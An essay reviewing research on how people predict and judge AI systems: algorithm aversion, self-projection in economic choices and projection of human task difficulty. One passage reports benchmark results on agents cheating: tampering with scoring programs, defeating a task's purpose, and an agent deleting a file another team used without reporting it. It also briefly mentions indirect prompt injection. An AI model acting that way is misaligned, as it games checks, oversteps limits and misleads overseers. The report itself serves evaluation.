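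Evelien Heyselaar found no politeness effect in a direct replication of the experiment, published in 2023 as *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. She suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. This is hard to reconcile with other researchers' view that social responses to machines can develop with repeated exposure. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked. One failed replication on desktop computers does not settle how people respond to chatbots, which converse far more fluently than any tutoring program of the 1990s.

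How people address an AI is poor evidence of their mental model of it. Someone who thanks a chatbot may still expect it to behave like a search engine.

### What makes a chatbot seem to have a mind

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Bongsu Kang and colleagues asked 123 people how conscious Claude 3 Opus seemed in 99 passages from conversations with it. The model seemed more conscious when it commented on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less conscious when it mainly displayed knowledge. If that generalises, a model will seem more like a machine when it answers factual questions than when it discusses its own answers.

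The impression can also change within a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) tracked 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history. Most first appeared only after several exchanges. A study with 1,101 people confirmed that users saw models that showed more of these behaviours as more human. An overseer who asks a model a few separate questions may therefore see it differently from someone who works with it for an afternoon.

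Pauketat and her colleagues studied what people infer about an AI's other human-like capacities when they are told it has one. They separated autonomy (governing oneself) from sentience (sensing and feeling), which stories about AI usually combine. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about an invented assistant called Corion that did calculations and searched for information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. In matching versions, Corion lacked these capacities. Participants then rated Corion's mind on scales from 0 to 100.

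People who read only that Corion had autonomy rated it about 30 points higher on sentience than people who read that it had none. Those who read only that it was sentient rated it about 37 points higher on autonomy than those who read that it was not. Nothing in the descriptions supported either inference, since a thermostat acts without feeling anything and a creature could feel a great deal without controlling what it does.

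In two further experiments, people read about both capacities, for instance that Corion was autonomous and felt nothing. The carry-over from one capacity to the other then shrank to roughly a quarter of its former size or less, relative to the spread of people's ratings, but did not disappear. People seem to use their general idea of a mind to fill in whatever a description leaves out, and mostly stop when they are given the missing information.

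This result looks more like theory than simulation, because people infer one capacity from another by assuming the two go together. But simulation could also explain it, since someone who imagines being a creature that enjoys a breeze may also imagine that the creature can decide to stay in it. Pauketat and colleagues measured people's impressions of Corion, an invented assistant, but did not ask anyone to predict what it would do next.

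For overseers, whether a machine seems autonomous matters more in practice than whether it seems to have feelings. If a company advertises that an agent can work on its own, buyers may assume that it also notices when something is wrong, as a person working alone would. Stating plainly what the agent cannot do should make buyers much less likely to assume this.

Autonomy made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was small. Sentience did so in only one of three. But on average, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did, most of all how much of a mind they saw in Corion.

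People can see a machine as partly like a person and partly like a machine. They often credit AI systems with planning and reasoning while denying them feelings. The essay on anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism from If Anyone Builds It describes a different mix in *The Matrix*, where the machines are cold and logical because they are machines, yet feel disgust at human emotion.

### Beliefs about machines in general

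When people treat a system as a machine, they apply general beliefs about machines to it, such as the belief that automation works almost perfectly. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet et al., 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid or another person. The students favoured the automated aid in questionnaires, but they were more likely to neglect helpful advice when it came from the aid than when it came from a person. The researchers attributed this to a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect a machine to be nearly flawless, so its errors stand out and count heavily against it.

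Stephanie Merritt and colleagues later tested that explanation in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). They measured high expectations separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken. Only all-or-none thinking was associated with larger drops in trust after errors. If that finding holds, lowering an overseer's expectations may help less than explaining that a system can fail on one kind of input but remain reliable on others.

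The usual name for this loss of trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In several of their experiments, participants had to forecast how well business students would do, using data from their applications. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

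The participants' reasons were general beliefs about people and models as forecasters. They thought a person was more likely than a model to learn from mistakes, improve with practice and notice exceptional cases, and that a model was better at applying the same standards every time. Since people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same sort of error, the difference must come from what they believe about machines and people, which is good evidence that theory plays a part.

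That theory is only partly right about language models. A model in use does not normally change its parameters because of a mistake in one conversation, so people are often right to doubt that it will learn from the mistake. Their belief that it will be consistent is less justified, because these models choose their words with some randomness. People also expect AI opponents in strategic games to be more rational than human ones, which is another belief about AI as a category.

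Algorithm aversion has limits. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the findings on algorithm aversion because their participants generally had not watched the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

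A human-like presentation may also soften the reaction. In the driving simulator, another car caused a collision that the self-driving car could not avoid, and riders in the car named Iris blamed it less than riders in the same car without a name. An overseer who pictures an AI as a colleague may forgive an error that would have made her abandon a tool, though neither response depends on how likely the error is to happen again.

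### Judging one AI by another

People also extend their judgment of one machine to others. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung call this "algorithmic transference" in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, such as the allocation of government benefits, made by either an AI system or an official. Those who read about an AI's mistake were more likely to expect the same mistake from another AI than those who read about an official's mistake were to expect it from another official. The paper attributes this difference to a belief that AI systems resemble one another more than people do.

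Moral judgments follow a similar but less regular pattern. *The AI Double Standard*, by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read about an assistant that acted immorally. When the assistant was described only as a chatbot or a human assistant, people thought worse of all chatbots or all human assistants to a similar degree. When the assistant had a name, the effect persisted for AIs but disappeared for humans. The Corion experiments suggest that attitudes toward AIs can worsen even without wrongdoing, since reading about one invented assistant's autonomy made "robots/AIs" as a group seem more harmful.

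Generalising in this way is sometimes sound. If two products run on the same language model, a failure in one is better evidence about the other than one clerk's mistake is about another clerk. It becomes a problem when people generalise from one model to a different one.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how large the differences are. One of its tests gives 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents and records how often they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished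 without reporting the deletion.

Each model's score is its average rate of cheating across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
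| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 alone. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But neither point could explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Someone who has watched Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat and concludes that "AI cheats" will waste time double-checking GPT-6.2 Astra for cheating. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A supervisor who has seen almost no cheating from Astra in months may move the same work to a cheaper model and check it just as lightly. On tasks like Gray Swan's, the share of runs with cheating could then rise from about one in a hundred to more than six in ten.

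A model's developer is also an unreliable guide to its behavior. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

A general belief about AI can still be right about what a system might do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It is therefore reasonable to expect that any current agent might cheat, but not to use one model's cheating rate to estimate another's.

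An overseer can't assume that a model that rarely cheats has few other faults, either. Gray Swan also tests how well models resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest on this test, although they cheat more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

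## Predicting an AI's choices from one's own

Gray Swan's scores help an overseer only with behaviour that someone has measured. People also let AI agents make choices that have no correct answer, such as how much of a budget to risk or how much to give to a charity. A good choice then depends on what the user wants, and a user guessing what the agent will do may well start from what she would do herself.

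*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people predict an AI's choices from their own by recording both their choices and their predictions. The paper distinguishes self-projection, expecting an AI to choose as one would oneself, from anthropomorphic projection, expecting it to choose as people on average would.

### What people chose and what they predicted

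In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 Americans online, who first made nine choices that affected their pay. They bet tokens on gambles, said how much they would want for waiting an extra month, shared tokens with a stranger, and played two games of strategy. They then read that an AI chatbot had been given the same choices on behalf of a busy user. They saw its exact instructions and predicted its average answers, earning ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. Participants did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced. It answered without writing out any reasoning.

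These are the average results, in tokens unless marked otherwise:

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as much | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |
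| Gift out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Gift out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 |
| Gift out of 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Gift out of 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants expected the chatbot to be a little more generous and patient than they were, but it was far more generous and patient than that.

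A simple rule about AI would not have corrected all these errors. Someone who believed chatbots are cautious would have done well on the first gamble but badly on the second, where GPT-4o bet more than people did. On the first gamble, participants expected the chatbot to bet slightly more than they had, but it bet little more than a third as much as they did.

### The belief formula

He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with a formula:

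*predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)*

The last bracket is the AI's bias, or how far its choice lies from the average person's. The number r is the share of this bias that the predictor anticipates, so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. The number ρ (rho) measures self-projection, which is the weight she puts on her own choice instead of the average person's. Someone with r = 1 and ρ = 0 predicts the AI correctly.

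The researchers could estimate r and ρ separately because self-projection cancels out across a group. Generous people predict too much generosity and stingy people too little, so these errors don't change the average prediction. The researchers could therefore calculate r by dividing the average difference people predicted between their own gifts and GPT-4o's by the actual difference. When people had 100 tokens to share, they predicted on average that GPT-4o would give 4.4 more than they did. It gave 21.7 more, so r was 4.4 ÷ 21.7, or 0.20. To estimate ρ, the researchers measured how much predictions rose with each extra token a person chose to give.

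In September 2025 they repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other participants instead of a chatbot's. This gave them a second ρ for each problem:

| Problem | r | ρ when predicting the AI | ρ when predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble (100 tokens) | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Second gamble (200 tokens) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Waiting for payment | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
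| Gift out of 100 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gift out of 300 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gift, doubled | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gift, halved | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Guessing game | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Participants thus anticipated at most a fifth of GPT-4o's bias. The figure for the first gamble is too high because the researchers calculated r from absolute distances, ignoring direction. The average prediction moved away from GPT-4o's choice, so r would be about −0.22 with direction included.

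All the values of ρ were clearly above zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate about 15 percentage points higher than people who did not. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because a single choice is a noisy measure of what someone prefers. Correcting for this noise in the gambles and gifts raised the range of ρ for the AI from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

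They also ruled out a simpler explanation, that people have a rough estimate of what the AI does and shift that estimate towards their own choice. If so, r and ρ would add up to 1, but their sum ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. A large part of each prediction must therefore have come from the participant's idea of what people in general do.

The finding about r is less general than the finding about ρ. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models. With 100 tokens to share, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. Participants' average prediction of 32 was far off for GPT-4o but almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini. Participants who did not know which model they were predicting could hardly have been right about all four. Self-projection is a problem with any model, because a chatbot given the same instructions for everyone gives the same average answer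 regardless of who is predicting it. People with different preferences who each expect the chatbot to share their own cannot all be right.

Averaging ten employees' predictions of what an agent will do would remove much of the self-projection, but it would not reduce the anthropomorphic projection, because all ten share it.

### How projection distorts delegation

Suppose a user would give away 10 of her 100 tokens, and predicts as the participants did on average. She expects GPT-4o to give

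*0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 27.3 + 0.20 × 21.7 ≈ 26 tokens.*

She expects GPT-4o to miss her preferred gift by 16 tokens. Suppose also that deciding herself would take time worth as much to her as avoiding a 20-token miss. She therefore delegates, and GPT-4o gives away 49 tokens, a miss of 39.

Correcting either mistake would have stopped her from handing the decision to GPT-4o. Without self-projection, she would have expected a gift of about 32 and a miss of 22. If she had anticipated GPT-4o's full bias but still projected her own preference, she would have expected a miss of about 33.

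He and colleagues prove that making an AI better aligned can leave such a user worse off. In their model, she can also act on a default without looking into the case. Suppose the default typically misses the best choice by 10, everyone wants the same thing, and users anticipate a fifth of the AI's bias (r = 0.2). If the AI always misses by 55, users expect it to miss by 11, which is worse than the default, so nobody uses it. If its developer then reduces the miss to 45, users expect a miss of 9 and start delegating whenever looking into a case seems too much trouble. In those cases they miss by 45 instead of the default's 10. Users with correct beliefs are no worse off, because they would not have used either version. Delegating beats the default only once the AI's real miss falls below 10.

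Self-projection has a similarly odd effect, in that a user with more unusual preferences can end up better off. Suppose that the AI does exactly what the average user wants, that ρ is 0.4, and that the default again misses by 10. A user whose preference is 16 away from the average expects the AI to miss by 9.6, so she sometimes delegates and gets a miss of 16. A user who is 18 away expects a miss of 10.8, so she never delegates and gets the default's miss of 10.

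These results come from a simplified model, and nobody in the experiment delegated anything. Real users can notice bad outcomes and stop delegating. They can also tell the AI what they want, and the model covers only the preferences the AI does not know about. But a user who assumes an agent already shares her preferences has little reason to write them down.

### Whether the participants were simulating

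People's errors clearly followed their own inclinations, which suggests simulation. To check that participants were not just repeating remembered answers, He and colleagues also asked them to predict a gift out of 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. Participants' own gifts in the other problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, whereas their bets explained less than 4%. This result would fit with participants imagining making the gift themselves. But someone who follows a rule of thumb, such as "half is fair", could apply it to the new problem and to the chatbot without imagining anything.

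A simulation with no correction for the difference between oneself and the AI would give a ρ of 1, but most of the values were around 0.4. This is consistent with simulation theory, because participants may have adjusted their own perspective only part of the way. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* treats this adjustment as a separate part of simulating someone. A ρ of 0.4 could also come from a mixed group in which four people in ten copied their own choice and the rest ignored it. A slope calculated across everyone cannot distinguish partial adjustment from a mixed group.

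The bigger limitation is that the experiment is correlational. Its registered plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), did not divide participants into different conditions, so the experiment did not manipulate their preferences. Several explanations besides simulation therefore remain possible.

Participants may have had no idea what a chatbot would do and used their own choices as a fallback. If so, people who know chatbots well should do this less, but the researchers found no sign of that. Among people who used generative AI at least two days a week, ρ was 0.06 lower, which is within the range of chance. It was no different among those with a paid subscription, and 0.08 higher among those who had ever used a text chatbot. None of these groups predicted more accurately. These results are weaker evidence against a fallback than they may seem,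 because using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't show someone how it gambles. People who took longer than average over a prediction showed slightly less self-projection. This is consistent with a fallback that some thought can override, but equally consistent with simulation, since correcting for one's own perspective takes effort.

Participants may instead have believed that developers build AI to behave like people, which could explain why the average prediction stayed near the average human choice. But participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to humans' did not project their own choices noticeably more than the others. Their predictions of GPT-4o were also about 8% more accurate, although a mistaken belief that AI is human-like should have made them less accurate. These results are evidence against an explicit belief, but participants may still have assumed that AI is human-like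 without noticing, just as people can be polite to a computer and deny it.

Ordinary false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people would choose as one does, is the hardest explanation to exclude. This tendency can be quite reasonable. *Confidence in uncertainty* points out that in an anonymous, one-time decision, one's own behaviour is the only evidence available. A participant could treat herself as a sample of one and expect a chatbot trained on human writing to do much as she would.

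The experiment on predicting other people supports this explanation. On average, ρ for the AI was 87% of ρ for people, about what one would expect if participants predicted the chatbot much as they would predict a person. In the guessing game, the average prediction was 48.6 for the chatbot and 48.5 for other people. Predictions about people were far more accurate, but mostly because people's choices do resemble those of other people. The comparison is inexact because the second group was seven years older on average and took part eight months later.

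False consensus does not show whether people use simulation or theory, because they might overestimate agreement with themselves either by imagining others in their position or by reasoning from their own case. He et al. show convincingly that people's predictions about an AI depend on their own preferences, but their data fit both explanations.

### Evidence that people treat an AI differently

Research on how well people think they understand machines suggests that calling something an AI changes how people predict its choices. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner's *The human black-box* (2022) found that people project their own understanding of a decision onto other humans more than onto algorithms, and so believe they understand human decisions better than they actually do.

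Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, built on this idea with a study of hospital infusions. They asked 130 people to imagine that spoiled food had made them ill and that either pharmacists or AI robots would prepare the infusion they needed. Participants rated how well they understood the preparation on a seven-point scale, described it in as much detail as they could, and then rated their understanding again. The rating fell from 5.65 to 4.51 for pharmacists but barely changed for robots, from 3.30 to 3.27. In another experiment, people who felt they understood pharmacists better did not score significantly higher on a short factual test.

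Gong and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how well they understand pharmacists because they project their own thinking onto them. Their experiment shows the overestimate but not its cause, since they did not measure projection. The rating for robots also had less room to fall.

These results don't contradict He and colleagues, because feeling that one understands how a system reaches its decisions is different from predicting what it will decide. Someone can admit that she doesn't know how a chatbot works and still predict that it will give away 30 tokens because she would. The difference between people and the AI is in the same direction in both lines of research. Here, ρ was higher for people in six of the nine problems, though the difference was not very large.

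Games in which players have to anticipate each other pose a sharper challenge. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person guessing game for a £3 prize. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50, so 33 is a good guess. If everyone guesses 33, 22 is better, and players who follow this reasoning to its end all choose 0. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects her opponents to think several steps ahead.

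The students guessed 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 was 4% against students and 15% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said that a language model could reason its way to 0, and another four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both explanations draw on beliefs about AI as a kind of opponent, which looks much more like theorizing about the models than simulating them.

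The students' beliefs were wrong about these models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, and their explanations were muddled. The students could not have learned this from winning or losing, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who both choose 50. A student who chose 0 because she expected the models to reason perfectly would have won £3 and had no reason to change her mind.

The evidence for the difference is not strong. All the students played against people first, and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task of the session. When the researchers left that session out, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

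Some of the students may also have been projecting their own reasoning onto the models. Those who had shown they could solve a simpler version of the game were more likely to choose 0 against the models, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have expected the models to reason as far as they could themselves, and other students to stop sooner.

Participants in the study by He and colleagues played nearly the same game and expected nothing special of the chatbot, although GPT-4o guessed much lower than they did. Several differences could explain this. Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited mostly from quantitative subjects and named the two models, while He and colleagues took a broader sample and referred only to an AI chatbot. The average guess of 51 in that broader sample also suggests that many participants had not worked out how the game rewards low numbers.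 People who miss a line of reasoning themselves are unlikely to expect it from a machine, whether they are simulating or not.

People can expect an AI to act as a person would and still judge it differently. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain how socially appropriate various ways of dividing £10 were. Half were told that a person made the division, and half that a language model made it on a person's behalf. Participants rated the model's divisions as less appropriate overall, although the most common response did not change. A user might therefore correctly predict that an agent will divide money as she would, but find that the recipients object more than if she had divided it herself.

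### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out whether people simulate an AI, researchers would have to change people's own preferences and see whether their predictions change too. They could give half the participants an unexpected bonus before the gambles, which might make them bet more freely, and tell everyone that the chatbot was choosing for a user who had received no bonus. If those with the bonus then expected larger bets from the chatbot, they would probably be failing to set their own state of mind aside. The experiment would need a second check, because people who were deliberately using themselves as a sample might make the same mistake if they did not realise that the bonus had influenced them.

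One such check is to show participants how a hundred other people chose before asking for their predictions. A participant's own choice then adds almost nothing to the evidence, so anyone who was treating it as a sample of one should stop relying on it. If ρ stayed near 0.4, the account of false consensus as a reasonable inference would no longer explain it.

Neither of these changes would rule out the possibility that participants just fall back on a familiar number. To test for this, participants should also predict the choices of something they wouldn't imagine themselves as, such as a simple program that follows a hidden formula. If their predictions for the program followed their own choices as closely as their predictions for the chatbot did, there would be little reason to call either set of predictions simulation.

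The influence of theory is easier to test. Researchers could tell some participants that the chatbot was trained to imitate people, and others that it was trained to earn as many tokens as possible. If the average prediction changed while ρ stayed the same, participants would be starting from their own choices and adjusting for what they believed about the chatbot. If ρ also fell, the description would be affecting whether they used their own choices to predict the chatbot's.

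*Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, a brain-imaging study, suggests another variation. Its participants predicted which of two colours another person would prefer. Some choices were between two primary colours, such as green and blue, about which people may have general beliefs. Others were between two shades of green, which are hard to tell apart in words, so general beliefs would help little in predicting the choice. Researchers could ask the same questions about an assistant choosing a colour for a user's wall. If people relied on their own taste more for the two greens than for green and blue, a stored belief about what AI systems like would be unlikely to explain that reliance.

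## Judging an AI's ability by what people find hard

When an AI does a task that has a correct answer, such as working out how much paint a wall needs, its overseer has to predict whether it will get the answer right. She may never have seen it do a calculation quite like it, so a natural approach is to ask how hard the task would be for a person. People judge each other this way too. If a decorator's new assistant couldn't work out the area of a wall, nobody would trust him with the harder job of pricing the whole house.

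Difficulty projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. Unlike the errors from self-projection, the errors it causes do not average out across a group, because people mostly agree about which tasks are hard. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that long division is harder than addition.

### The ability model

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the economists Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge performance using a simple model, much like the one examiners use to score standardised tests. In this model, a person or AI has a single level of ability in a given field, and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

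Suppose an overseer thinks that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. She expects a strong system to solve 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and a weak system to solve 80% and 20%. Before she has seen it do anything, she gives it a 45% chance on a hard problem, halfway between 70% and 20%. Then it fails an easy problem. A strong system does that 2% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) the chance that this system is strong falls from 50% to

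*0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20) ≈ 9%.*

Her forecast for a hard problem falls with it, to 0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 20%, or about 25%. The same calculation gives the other cases:

| What she sees | Chance that the system is strong | Her forecast for a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| It fails an easy problem | 9% | 25% |
| It fails a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| It solves an easy problem | 55% | 48% |
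| It solves a hard problem | 78% | 59% |

All of this is sound if problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. But if the AI's success is unrelated to how hard people find a problem, failing an easy problem should lower her forecast as much as failing a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the projection itself with a second formula:

*perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI*

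Someone with a λ (lambda) of 1 judges entirely by what people find hard, and someone with a λ of 0 knows what the AI finds hard. The paper derives the formula by supposing that a person starts from human difficulty and adjusts it using a rough impression of the AI. The less reliable that impression is, the larger λ should be. The paper therefore doesn't commit to calling projection a bias, since a user who knows almost nothing about a system may have no better starting point.

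### Predictions about school mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They gave the problems to adults online, to measure how hard each one was for people, and to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems. It failed roughly a fifth at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

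In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success and 222 others predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and made a forecast for each, earning small payments for right answers and accurate forecasts. On average they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate did not change with difficulty. They therefore overestimated it on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest, where people most needed help.

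Forecasts for ChatGPT fell by 3.2 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty, about half as fast as forecasts for people. This may be partial projection, or participants may have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics but still finds hard problems harder. Consistent with the second explanation, among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts for people fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

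Participants then learned whether ChatGPT, or the person, had solved another problem, and revised their forecast for a hard one. They revised in the direction the ability model predicts. For every 10 points of difficulty in the problem, a success raised their forecast for ChatGPT by an extra 1.6 points, and a failure lowered it by 0.8 points less. The effect of difficulty after a failure is much smaller than in the worked example, where the difference between failing an easy problem and a hard one was 9 points.

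Participants may have used both theory and simulation to make these forecasts. The assumption that a single ability explains success on many problems is a theory about performance. Participants had also just tried each problem, and may have judged its difficulty by how much they struggled with it themselves. The main analysis cannot separate the two because it relates forecasts only to a problem's average difficulty. One way to separate them would be to compare forecasts for the same problem from people who solved it and people who did not. If those who solved it gave ChatGPT better odds, they would be projecting their own success as well as using what they know about people in general.

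### Why experience may not correct the error

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person keeps a wrong assumption about an AI even after watching it for a long time, because what she sees depends on what she has already decided to delegate.

Suppose a manager's staff solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while an AI solves 66% of each. She should give the hard problems to the AI and leave the easy ones with her staff.

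If she starts with that arrangement, she sees the AI solve 66% of the hard problems against her staff's 23%. Under the ability model, this means the AI is more able than her staff and therefore better at everything, so she gives it the easy problems too. The AI does worse on those than her staff did, but she has to explain both results with a single number, its ability. Its large lead on hard problems outweighs its small deficit on easy ones, so she keeps using it for everything.

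If she instead starts by trying the AI only on easy problems, she sees it score 66% against her staff's 78%, decides it is less able than they are, and drops it without finding out how good it is at hard problems.

In this model, a manager's way of using the AI is stable (a Berk-Nash equilibrium) if the belief that best explains its results also gives her reason to continue. Using the AI for nothing is always stable, because a manager who never uses it sees nothing to contradict her low opinion of it. Using it for everything is stable if it performs well enough overall. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, using it for only one type of problem is never stable, even when that would be best. In an extension where the AI improves over time, such a person adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

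Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment using the success rates in this example. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had solved it. They then decided who would do a final ten easy and ten hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box", described in the instructions without reference to a human.

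| Final decision | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for all the problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

More than half of the participants chose the best division even with Morgan, so most people do not project as completely as the manager in the proof. Those who used the AI for everything could expect 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 they could have expected with the best division.

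The evidence that the black-box framing improves decisions is mixed. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, those who saw the AI as a black box also used it for everything less often, but they did not choose the best division more often. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that these participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so for the second sample they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level. The framing also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but they still used it for everything less often when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for this. A human-like presentation probably encourages people to use an AI for everything, but it is less certain that removing it helps them choose well.

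This result suggests that participants relied on a theory of the system rather than on simulation, because the framing changed what they believed about the system but didn't change the participants themselves. Those who worked with the black box also stopped treating success on one type of problem as a sign of success on the other. A simulation theorist could reply that people are less inclined to imagine themselves as a black box than as Morgan.

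### Strange mistakes

People also expect an AI to misunderstand questions in the ways a person might. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that the site's staff have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps her, but a person would be far more likely to mistake her question for one about installation than for one about food.

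Researchers picked five pairs of failed answers from about 2,200 real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one mistake (the "natural" one) than the other (the "strange" one). Another 905 parents and expectant parents then saw three good answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot, followed by two bad ones. Half saw natural mistakes and half saw strange ones. The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the natural ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the strange-mistake group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the natural-mistake group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. The size of this difference is very uncertain because so few people used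 it.

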